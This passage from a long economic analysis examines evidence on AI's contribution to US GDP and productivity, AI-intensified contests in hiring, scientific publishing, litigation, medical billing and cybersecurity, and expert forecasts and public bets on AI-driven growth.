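AI has had a much clearer effect on GDP through construction and equipment. According to Fortune (2025), the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Furman thought that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown faster. In very rough terms, he thought this could have replaced about half of the boom's contribution. That would leave AI responsible for around 46% of growth in those six months. He therefore disagreed with the common reading of the 92% figure, that the economy would hardly have grown without AI.

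The 92% figure also does not subtract imports. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $7 billion on foreign chips and servers. Investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the $7 billion because other countries produced that equipment, so the project adds only $3 billion to American GDP. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) tries to adjust for imports. It finds that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, but that the net contribution varied a great deal from quarter to quarter because imports sometimes offset much of the investment.

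S&P Global calculates that US GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5% larger than it would have been if investment in data centres and related technology had followed its 2011–2022 trend. Deloitte attributes about half of US growth since 2025 to technology investment driven by AI. The Deloitte figure deserves less weight, because official statistics do not separate AI from other technology and much of this spending would have happened anyway.

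Construction can support growth only while spending keeps rising. If a country increases its spending on data centres from 1% to 2% of GDP in a year, and buys everything at home, this adds about one percentage point to growth. If it then keeps spending 2%, the contribution almost disappears. The boom also raises some prices. Carollo and colleagues find that the prices of memory chips and software have risen enough to raise overall inflation.

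Lasting growth has to come from the firms that use the data centres. Most of these firms rent AI by subscription instead of buying equipment. In the executive survey that Patria.cz summarises, extra capital per worker accounts for only about 15% of the short-run productivity gain that firms attribute to AI. If that is right, the gains from using AI should eventually raise total factor productivity as well as output per hour.

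### National productivity

Output per hour has grown faster in this decade than in the last one, but it did so before most firms used AI. The table combines official figures from The Tribune and from Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% a year |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% a year |
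| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The newest release attracted attention for a growth rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate, so output per hour rose by about 0.9% over the three months. The change over a full year is more reliable, and BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts it at 2.1%. Growth has slowed since 2024, even though AI agents improved greatly and many more firms adopted them. The slowdown is hard to reconcile with a large effect from AI, but it doesn't show that AI has no effect, because something else could have slowed growth.

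Carollo and colleagues also conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity so far appears small, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Lichtenberg reports a Kansas City Fed analysis which found that a small set of industries accounted for most of the improvement. That pattern could mean that AI has helped only its earliest users, but productivity in those industries might also have grown faster for reasons unrelated to AI.

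Firms can raise output per hour without any new technology. Suppose a restaurant keeps six cooks through a quiet year when four could do the work. If two leave and the restaurant still serves as many meals, output per hour rises by half, although nobody has learned to cook any faster. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a July 2026 analysis by the economist Philip Luck, argues that firms across much of the American economy have done something similar, keeping workers during the pandemic in case demand recovered and later letting their numbers shrink relative to output.

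The San Francisco Fed's estimate of total factor productivity, which is adjusted for how hard firms work their people and machines, grew by only 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. Such estimates are noisy, and one bad year proves little. But the figure would probably be higher if AI had already made firms much better at turning labour and equipment into output.

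Luck also compared industries. If AI were responsible, the industries most exposed to it should have cut their use of labour the most or become more productive the fastest. He tried six measures of exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, and none predicted either outcome. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept through 2021 did predict how sharply its growth in hours later fell. However, his productivity data for individual industries end in 2024, so they don't capture any effect of the agents that spread in 2025 and 2026.

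Surplus workers cannot easily explain all of the rise in productivity. Keeping them lowers productivity at first and letting them go raises it again, so the two effects should roughly cancel out over the period since 2019. Yet output per hour is about 5% higher than it would have been at the previous decade's rate of growth. Mint suggests that changes in the workforce explain part of the recent rise, since tighter immigration rules and a fall in temporary jobs removed many workers with below-average output. If eight workers produce £50 an hour each and two produce £25, the average is £45. When the two less productive workers leave, the average rises to £50, although total output has fallen.

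Soto and colleagues compared sectors with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Output per hour grew faster in the highly exposed group, which includes finance and information, but this gap has been fairly consistent over time and existed before AI, so it isn't evidence of AI's effects. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether the gap widens, though that might also have other causes.

Lichtenberg cites a more favourable estimate from the St. Louis Fed, which used workers' reports to calculate that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024. This is about half a percentage point a year, several times the rate in Acemoglu's estimate. The calculation makes two big assumptions, that workers judge correctly how much time they save and that they use that time productively. But it does not conflict with the national data. Productivity growth fell by 0.9 points between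 2024 and 2025, so other changes could easily hide a half-point contribution from AI.

### What the statistics could be missing

Official figures might also miss real gains, such as the value of free services. Suppose 150 million Americans each get $1,000 worth of help a year from a free chatbot. The total would be $150 billion, or about 0.5% of GDP, and GDP includes almost none of it. Counting it would add just over 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over the nearly four years since ChatGPT appeared. That would be a real improvement in people's lives, but far too small to transform the economy.

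Falling prices can hide a larger amount. Suppose AI lets a translation agency halve its prices and translate 200 pages for the £1,000 it used to charge for 100. If statisticians notice the price cut, they correctly record that output has doubled. If they assume the agency's prices rose by 3% like everyone else's, they record a fall in output of about 3%. Serdar Ozkan, one of the St. Louis economists, thinks AI may be making its own output too cheap for its benefits to appear in the statistics. But customers still gain, since they have money left for other things, and the error arises only if statisticians miss the price cut.

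Even then, GDP may be accurate. If a car manufacturer buys the translations, statisticians underestimate the agency's output, but they also underestimate how much translation the manufacturer uses, so they attribute the agency's gain to the manufacturer. The two errors cancel in the national total. Underestimating the agency's output affects GDP mainly when households, governments or foreign customers buy the service.

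Improvements in quality are harder to measure. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, whose work Fruits and Stout review, argue that national accounts may understate AI's contribution when it saves time or produces better text, code and designs without raising revenue. If a doctor sees the same number of patients but misses fewer diseases, the care is more valuable, but the statistics may not record the improvement. Firms may also be spending time on training and new procedures that is not counted as investment, as happens at the bottom of a J-curve.

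These are good reasons not to treat weak growth figures as proof that AI achieves little, but they cannot show that the missing gains exist. Statisticians had similar problems measuring free search engines, maps and video calls. Hidden gains change the trend only if the measurement error grows. If official figures understated GDP growth by half a point in 2019 and understate it by the same amount now, AI has not caused a hidden acceleration.

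### Why both sides can accept the same figures

If Acemoglu's estimate is right, AI would have raised productivity by less than 0.3% over four years, far too little to see in national data. The data would also look much the same at this stage if AI's gains were delayed, as electricity's were. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, accepts the finding that AI has so far done little for productivity, but expects the gains to arrive later. Carollo and colleagues likewise think AI is likely to have large and persistent effects. The figures are evidence against forecasts of several extra percentage points of growth by 2026, because an effect that large would be difficult to miss.

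Whether bottlenecks persist is more informative than the current size of the gain. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review overtook human review within months of the order to double output, so firms can sometimes remove a bottleneck quickly. In Demirer and colleagues' wider sample, however, releases still lagged far behind the amount of code. If releases catch up and people use the new software, human tasks will have limited growth only temporarily in the industry where AI has advanced furthest. If not, there is less reason to expect growth to surge in hospitals and on building sites, where the work is more physical and mistakes are more serious.

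## Observation: has AI made existing contests more costly?

National statistics can't show how much of AI's help goes into contests, because GDP counts much of that competition as output. Studies of particular contests are more informative. People have submitted far more job applications and scientific papers, and filed far more lawsuits, since AI made them easy to write, and those who have to read them are under strain. There is much less evidence that the contestants themselves end up worse off.

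Three signs suggest that gains are cancelling out: both sides put in more effort, the results do not improve, and other people bear extra costs. Each sign can mislead on its own. Extra effort may produce something useful, and results may stay flat because the tool doesn't work. More paperwork may not raise costs either, as Ana and Ben's lawsuit showed, unless more people enter the contest or somebody else has to read it.

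### A race for speed before generative AI

The best-measured contest of this kind is in financial markets. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a cable between Chicago and the New York area at a cost of about $300 million. It cut a message's round-trip time from 16 thousandths of a second to 13. Traders wanted it because contracts on the S&P 500 share index trade in Chicago, while a fund that tracks the same index trades in New York. When the price rises in Chicago, the trader whose order reaches New York first can buy the fund at the old price.

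Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied this trade in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Between 2005 and 2011, the duration of the typical opportunity fell from 97 thousandths of a second to 7, but the typical profit per unit traded hardly changed. Traders' investment in speed affected who won the profit but not how large it was. Other investors pay for the race. Firms that offer to buy and sell shares sometimes lose money because faster traders act on an out-of-date price before the firms can change it, and they cover those losses by charging everybody slightly more.

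*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), by Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill, uses the London Stock Exchange's message records for 43 days in 2015, which, unlike ordinary market records, include attempts to trade that came too late. Shares in a typical large company had about one race a minute, and the winner was often less than 10 millionths of a second ahead. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up roughly a fifth of trading in these shares. The paper estimates that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%, and that they are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. That total, less than 0.01% of world output, is extrapolated from London and measures the prizes, not what firms spend on speed.

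Most exchanges handle orders one at a time, so a tiny lead can decide who trades. Budish and his colleagues would end the race by having exchanges run batch auctions instead, collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then filling them all at a single price. A trader who was a thousandth of a second faster would benefit only if news arrived in the last thousandth of a second before a batch closed, or about 1% of the time. If several traders saw the news in time, they would have to outbid one another, so most of the profit would go to the seller.

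Taiwan's stock exchange ran batch auctions until 2020, so a large market can work this way. But it then switched to continuous trading, and exchanges elsewhere have little reason to adopt batch auctions because they earn money by selling fast connections.

### Job applications

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studcies 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small programming jobs on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Applicants name a price and write a short proposal. The site records when they open the job advert and when they apply, which gives a rough measure of the time they spend.

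| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Average time per application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Applicants' total time per job | about 43 minutes | about 68 minutes |
| Chance that an application succeeds (before = 1) | 1 | 0.45 |
| Chance that a job leads to a hire (before = 1) | 1 | 0.97 |

Each application took about a quarter less time, but applicants together spent around 60% more time applying for each job. This estimate comes from multiplying the first two rows. It is approximate because Galdin and Silbert could not time every application and the later timings cover only the final months. AI may not have caused all of the increase. Workers used the site's own AI writing tool for only 14% of the later applications, although others may have used ChatGPT without the site recording it.

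Employers also lost a useful clue about applicants. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was clearly more tailored to the job than average improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. Workers who wrote such proposals put in more effort and were more likely to finish the job. After ChatGPT, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted who would finish.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the market with no informative proposals at all. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These widely quoted figures come from a model, not from observed hiring. The model's overall loss is also small. The combined gains of workers and employers fall by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spend time writing. On the other hand, the simulation starts from the market before ChatGPT, so it leaves out what it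 costs employers to sort through twice as many applications. Galdin says employers receive around 60 within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

Other studies confirm that cover letters have lost value, but find little wider harm. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also uses data from the website and finds no evidence that overall matching rates or wages changed. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but applicants did not get more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that get little attention from recruiters.

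AI can also help employers learn more about applicants. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a person or an AI voice agent, while human recruiters still decided whom to hire. Applicants whom the AI interviewed received 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job after 30 days. Better matches benefit both employers and workers. Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton found that software that corrected jobseekers' CVs raised their chance of being hired by 8%, but some of that gain probably came at the expense of applicants without the software, as when only Ana had AI.

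### Scientific papers

Researchers compete for jobs and grants partly by publishing, and journals have limited space and few reviewers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review. It counted an author as an AI adopter once one of her abstracts looked machine-written, and compared her later output with that of similar authors. Adopters posted 36% more papers on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% more on a biology site and 60% more on a social science site.

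These gains are probably overstated. Someone who writes more papers has more chances to set off the detector, so the method tends to select people whose output is already rising. Thomas Renault and colleagues found similar increases in simulations where AI had no effect at all, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), but *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) defends the link.

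The total number of papers on arXiv gives the critics some support. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, analysed the monthly totals without trying to detect AI text. Outside computer science, they kept growing by about 8% a year from 2022 to late 2025. If a quarter of authors had adopted AI and each posted 36% more papers, the total should have risen by an extra 9%.

A clear jump came only after companies released AI agents that could work through long tasks. From December 2025 to September 2026, the number of papers outside computer science was 17% above its earlier trend. Mathematics papers more than doubled, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026, mostly because more people were posting papers. Growth in theoretical particle physics papers rose from 4% to 22%, while growth in experimental particle physics papers fell from 14% to 11%, as one would expect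 if agents can calculate and write but can't run experiments. The timing doesn't prove that agents caused the jump, but they can do much of the work on a paper. An AI agent gathered and analysed the data for Contaldi's own paper and wrote the first draft under his direction.

More papers could mean more knowledge. A correct new theorem is useful to every mathematician, even if its author was only trying to get a job. But that depends on whether the extra papers are any good, and evidence from one journal is discouraging. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,957 submissions to the management journal Organization Science. Submissions had risen by 42% since ChatGPT's release, and heavily AI-written papers accounted for nearly all of the increase. The writing had become harder to read, and editors rejected almost all of the AI-written papers.

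The increase in AI writing was larger at business schools that had earlier changed what they published in response to an influential list of journals. This supports the idea that competition drives the increase, because these schools probably put more pressure on staff to publish in particular journals. The burden falls on the volunteers who edit and review for the journal. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that over 30% of reviews also show some AI involvement. Gartenberg and colleagues found that AI-written reviews were narrower and focused less on data.

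All three signs are present at this journal, but AI may still make science fairer. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43 to 89% more papers, compared with 24 to 46% more for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. The selection problem affects both groups, so the gap between them is more believable than either range. But at Organization Science, the newcomers and teams from non-English-speaking countries who used AI most did no better in review, and may have done worse.

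arXiv has responded by changing the rules. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. From 1 October it has limited each person to two new papers a month. Unlike a batch auction, this cap reduces the number of papers without changing what researchers gain by publishing. It may also do little in mathematics, where most of the increase came from additional authors. A university that judged applicants on their three best papers would give them less reason to write a tenth.

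### Lawsuits without lawyers

The US federal courts provide the most detailed evidence on a contest with two opposing sides. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer was about 11% for nearly two decades, but had risen to 16.8% by the 2025 financial year. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to 41,490, while the number in which everyone had a lawyer barely changed.

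The increase is concentrated in types of case where writing a clear complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit. Patent cases, which need lasting expertise, hardly changed. Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through an AI detector, which flagged 0.1% of those from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026.

The number of court record entries per case also rose. By spring 2025, a case with a self-represented party had 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. When both sides had lawyers, the number rose from 18.2 to 22.5. Because there were also more self-represented cases, each court handled about two and a half times as many entries from them as before. Cases took no longer to finish and ended in much the same ways.

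| How self-represented cases ended (within 180 days) | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented party lost in another way | 19% | 13% |
| The self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that judges dismissed 61.1% of complaints that seem to be AI-written, compared with 53.6% of other complaints from self-represented people. The two papers' findings are compatible. About 14% of the complaints in Cohen-Sasson's comparison had clear signs of AI, so their 7.5-point higher dismissal rate would raise the overall rate by only about one point. People who use AI may also have weaker cases to begin with, so the gap doesn't show that AI harmed their chances.

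The success rate has stayed constant, but more people now win settlements because many more take part. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 to over 900 a quarter, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Each additional settlement therefore came with between two and three additional dismissals. If the people who settled had good claims that they could not otherwise have brought, they benefited, and that benefit should be weighed against the court's extra work.

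Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes one such person. Nan Zhong approached about 80 lawyers and organisations about suing four universities that had rejected his son. None would take the case, so he used AI to sue, and he has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts warns in the same article that nobody has shown that AI causes lawsuits that would not otherwise have happened. Consumer debt and defaults have also risen, and self-represented filings grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, before litigants had these AI tools. The recent increase is much larger and faster, so AI probably explains a good part of it.

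Immigration cases in Vermont show how hard it can be to separate a benefit from a contest. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*, self-represented filings there rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100. Nearly all came from people asking the court to make the immigration agency decide long-delayed applications. More people get an answer if the lawsuits make the agency work faster, but if its staffing is fixed, those who sue move ahead of those who don't.

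Judges have few ways to keep up. Only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships, and Shah and Levy say current guidance prohibits judges from drafting opinions with AI. They suggest relaxing that rule or sending simple cases to lower courts. Cases still finish as quickly as before, so the courts seem to be coping for now, but the records don't show whether judges give each case less thought.

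### Medical bills

American hospitals earn more when they record a patient's condition as more serious, and insurers save money when they refuse a claim. Hospitals use AI to write notes, suggest billing codes and draft appeals, while insurers use it to check claims. Medical billing is therefore a natural place to look for cases where one side's gains from AI may cancel out the other's, but no study seems to follow both sides as closely as Shah and Levy follow the courts. Most of the good evidence predates generative AI.

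Disputes between hospitals and private insurers over claims are expensive. In a survey by Premier, a company that works for hospitals, private insurers initially refused about 15% of claims in 2022 and eventually paid more than half of those. Premier estimated that hospitals and other providers spent $19.7 billion a year disputing refusals. Premier's members have an interest in a high figure, but when an insurer refuses a claim and later pays it in full, both sides do extra work without changing who bears the cost.

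Automation can increase refusals. A US Senate committee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, a large insurer, refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating its reviews. The report doesn't show that automation caused the whole increase. Insurers also seek payments themselves. In Medicare, the public programme for older Americans, the government pays private plans more for sicker members. Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton found that these plans recorded their members as 6 to 16% sicker than the same people would have appeared in the traditional programme, at taxpayers' expense.

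Patients can also lose from billing disputes. Abe Dunn and colleagues estimated that billing problems cost doctors 18% of their revenue from Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, compared with 2.4% from commercial insurers. As a result, doctors were less willing to accept Medicaid patients. If AI made it cheaper to correct a rejected claim, more of these patients might find a doctor, even if neither insurers nor doctors gained at the other's expense.

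AI note-taking also has benefits outside the dispute over payment. In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, one tool cut the time doctors spent on notes by just under 10%, while another made no clear difference. A more complete note may lead to a higher bill, but it may also help the next doctor. Researchers would need to track the same patients' bills, refused claims and health to tell which effect is larger.

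### Attack and defence in computer security

Spending on computer security and losses from cybercrime have both risen. The research company Gartner forecast that organisations would spend $213 billion on security worldwide in 2025, up about 10% from 2024. Losses that Americans reported to the FBI rose by a third in 2024, to $16.6 billion. These figures are weak evidence about AI, although they look like two of the three signs. People do more online every year, and much of the FBI's total comes from investment fraud and similar scams that security software does little to prevent.

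Some defenders have also done better. Ransom payments to hackers who lock up victims' data fell by about a third in 2024, to just over $800 million, according to the analysis company Chainalysis. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software. The systems repaired 43 of them, and the average cost per task was about $150.

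Computer security differs from a lawsuit, in which a lawyer can always add another argument, because a program has a limited number of flaws and a repair can permanently remove one for everybody who installs it. Making flaws easier to find could therefore help defenders more than attackers in the long run, provided that defenders install repairs quickly and do not create new flaws faster than they fix old ones. Neither condition is certain, since many organisations run old software and AI has greatly increased the amount of new code.

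### How much of the economy is zero-sum?

These contests make up a small part of the economy. Legal services are a little over 1% of US GDP, and much of that work, such as drafting wills and contracts, is not a contest. William Shrank and colleagues estimated in 2019 that administrative complexity wasted $266 billion a year in American health care, or about 1.2% of GDP. Security spending is about 0.2% of world output. Even with scientific publishing and high-speed trading, the total comes to roughly 3%. Hiring occurs in every industry but takes up little of most workers' time.

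The studies that observe AI directly cover far less. Employers paid just over $130 million through Freelancer in its 2024 financial year, and state and local courts handle over 90% of American civil cases. Comparable evidence is lacking for much of Turner's list, including advertising, tax planning and lobbying. The cases above show that AI can intensify contests, but they can't show that contests are taking up a growing share of all work.

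There is no agreed estimate of that share. One way to estimate it is to classify jobs, as Arjun Jayadev and Samuel Bowles did for what they call guard labour, the people who enforce rules and protect property. They put it at roughly a quarter of the US labour force in 2002. Their definition includes police, soldiers and supervisors, as well as prisoners and the unemployed, so a narrower one would give a much smaller figure. Their definition also leaves out most of the advertisers and traders on Turner's list.

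Another approach is to ask workers. Robert Dur and Max van Lent used surveys from 47 countries and found that about 8% of workers considered their jobs useless to society, while another 17% were unsure. But a litigator may believe she is useful because she helps her clients, even when the opposing lawyer cancels out her work.

Economists can also estimate waste by adding up the value of the prizes. In 1974 Anne Krueger estimated that government favours such as import licences were worth about 7% of national income in India, and that import licences alone were worth about 15% in Turkey. To treat these figures as waste, she had to assume that people spent as much to win the favours as they were worth. If people spent only half that much, as Ana and Ben did, the waste would be half as large.

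Rule changes offer a better test, because they show what society loses when everybody competes less. arXiv's new limit is a small example. If researchers post far fewer papers but solve just as many important problems, most of the missing papers were probably written only to compete. If useful results also become rarer, the competition was producing something of value. Comparing results before and after limits on court filings, insurance appeals or election spending could gradually build an estimate for the whole economy, though each comparison would need a way to measure what the contest was supposed to produce.

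## Forecasts of AI's economic effects, and how earlier predictions turned out

The evidence so far cannot show how AI will affect growth in the 2030s, so both sides rely on forecasts. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, ranging from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to about 30 points in GATE, Epoch AI's model.

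The forecasters are answering different questions, which explains much of this gap. The table adds estimates from the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania), the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

| Forecast | Added to yearly growth | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | Does about 5% of tasks within ten years |
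| Penn Wharton | 0.15 points | Firms profitably automate 23% of exposed work |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | Replaces up to a quarter of current work |
| Korinek and Suh | Growth of 18% a year in all | Can do every task within 20 years |
| GATE | About 30 points | Automates most tasks within 20 years |

The last two rows show what would happen under particular assumptions, which their authors may not expect to hold. Ege Erdil, who led the work on GATE, has said he doesn't personally predict growth of 30% a year over the next ten years. To compare the two sides fairly, we need to know what sceptical economists expect if AI does become extremely capable.

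### What economists expect from very capable AI

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents estimated how likely each of three levels of AI capability was by 2030, and how fast the US economy would grow in each case.

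| Level of AI by 2030 | What it can do | Economists' average probability | Their median growth forecast for 2025–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unloads dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate | Nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days; drives taxis anywhere people can drive | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Outdoes people at most mental and physical tasks; cuts years of research to months or days; robots can help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% |

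A capability counted only if AI could match people's cost and reliability today. Respondents could still assume that laws, habits or technical difficulties would delay its use.

Taking all three possibilities together, the median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in both 2025–29 and 2045–49. That is higher than most official and private forecasts. Of the nine forecasts for 2025–29 that Karger and colleagues compared, eight lie between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's is 2.8%. The two that extend to the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%. But 2.5% is barely faster than the 2.4% that the United States averaged from 2021 to 2025.

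The other groups largely agreed about the next few years. They differed more about the late 2040s, especially if AI progress is rapid.

| Group | Growth in 2045–49, all things considered | If AI progress is rapid | Typical 80% range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
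| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

Even people who work on AI mostly expected single-digit growth in a world where machines had outperformed people at most tasks for at least 15 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists several reasons the economists gave: the slow spread of earlier technologies, an ageing population, trade wars, the years needed to build power stations and robot factories, and the fact that no rich country has sustained double-digit growth. Some economists also thought rapid progress could reduce output by causing unrest or leading many people to stop working.

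Much of the disagreement therefore remains even when both sides assume the same technology. But the economists' figure is surprisingly low. Under rapid progress, they expect the US economy to be about 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. In the weak-link model, making a fifth of the economy's tasks free would have the same effect at σ = 0, as would making a tenth free at σ = 0.5. Robots that cost as much as workers need not raise output much when they arrive in 2030, but they would then have 20 years to get cheaper, and the economists seem to expect little from this.

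The economists may think that firms will adopt the machines extremely slowly. Karger and colleagues suggest that they may also have stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed them prominently. The 3.5% growth forecast is good evidence of what economists believe, but weaker evidence of how such machines would affect growth.

The sample also has limits. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known people. Weighting the answers to match the people invited made little difference, but weighting cannot correct for every difference between people who volunteer and people who don't.

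### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 to test Cunningham's argument that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. About 84% of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement over how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI, and only 0.3% from disagreement over which level of AI to expect.

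This result is less decisive than it looks. If everyone thinks rapid progress would add about one percentage point to growth, their views on how likely it is barely affect their growth forecasts. The middle half of the economists gave it a probability between about 7% and 20%, and going from one end of that range to the other changes expected growth by only about 0.1 percentage points. Few people who expect double-digit growth took part, so the calculation does little to explain why they disagree with everyone else.

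In February 2026, members of another Forecasting Research Institute panel thought rapid AI progress was more likely than Karger's earlier respondents did, but made similar economic forecasts. This suggests that many experts can come to expect faster AI progress without expecting much more economic growth. However, the two surveys asked different people, so they cannot show that anyone changed their mind.

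### Forecasts of ten per cent and more

People at AI companies often expect much faster growth. Besides Amodei's 10 to 15% a year, Moll and Imas cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice.

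Moll and Imas interpret Douglas's remark as growth of 100% a year, but he may have meant something milder. Two doublings in ten years require growth of about 15% a year, and three require 23%. Even 15% is far above any of Karger's medians. If AI progress is rapid, the economists as a group still put the chance of growth above 8.4% in the late 2040s at only one in ten. They also thought rapid progress unlikely, so by their estimates the chance of both rapid progress and such growth is little more than 1%.

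Moll and Imas suspect that insiders generalise too readily from their own surroundings. A programmer whose work has changed completely in a year may assume that the same will soon happen in hospitals and hotels. Moll and Imas also mention wishful thinking and the appeal of elegant growth models. These are plausible reasons why insiders might be wrong, but they don't show that insiders are wrong. Economists may have a similar bias, since someone who has spent a career studying 2% growth may find it hard to imagine any other rate.

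### Bets on explosive growth

In August 2026, Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill bet $60,000 on very fast economic growth, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. A rebound from a recession therefore wouldn't be enough to win, and neither would counting AI systems as part of the population.

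At odds of four to one, someone who puts the chance of such growth above 20% has reason to bet on it, and someone with a lower estimate has reason to bet against it. Taking the bet doesn't show how far either person's estimate is from 20%. Optimists may need to be more confident than the odds imply, because if they won they would probably be living in a very rich economy, where an extra $100,000 would matter less to them. But MacAskill's $40,000 would go to a charity working on AI safety and related risks, which might value it a great deal then.

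GDP per person is growing by roughly 2% a year, so the optimists are not yet any closer to winning the bet. The growth rate would have to double about every two and a half years to reach 15% by the end of 2033. The bet is also a poor test of Amodei's forecast, because growth of 12% a year would prove him right but Moll and Ho would still win.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has bet Ted Sanders that world output or energy use will exceed its previous yearly peak by 30% in some year before 2043. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan says he is ready to bet against Barnett on the same theme. Caplan still doubts that AI will transform growth, although he admits that he will probably lose an earlier bet with Barnett on whether AI could get top marks in his economics exams.

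### Gordon against Brynjolfsson

A more modest bet is much closer to being settled. Brynjolfsson predicted that US output per hour outside farming and government would grow by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon, who expects recent inventions to raise living standards less than the great inventions of the past did, bet against him. Andrew McAfee, a friend and business partner of Brynjolfsson, writes in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* that Gordon pointed to growth of only 1.1% a year in the 2010s. Growth in that decade was nearer 1.5% a year, according to later figures.

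Brynjolfsson is ahead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts productivity growth at 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. Gordon can now win only if growth averages less than about 1% a year for the rest of the decade, slower than in the 2010s. On the forecasting website Metaculus, *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gives Brynjolfsson a 66% chance of winning. That looks low given the current figures, but only 14 people contributed to the forecast.

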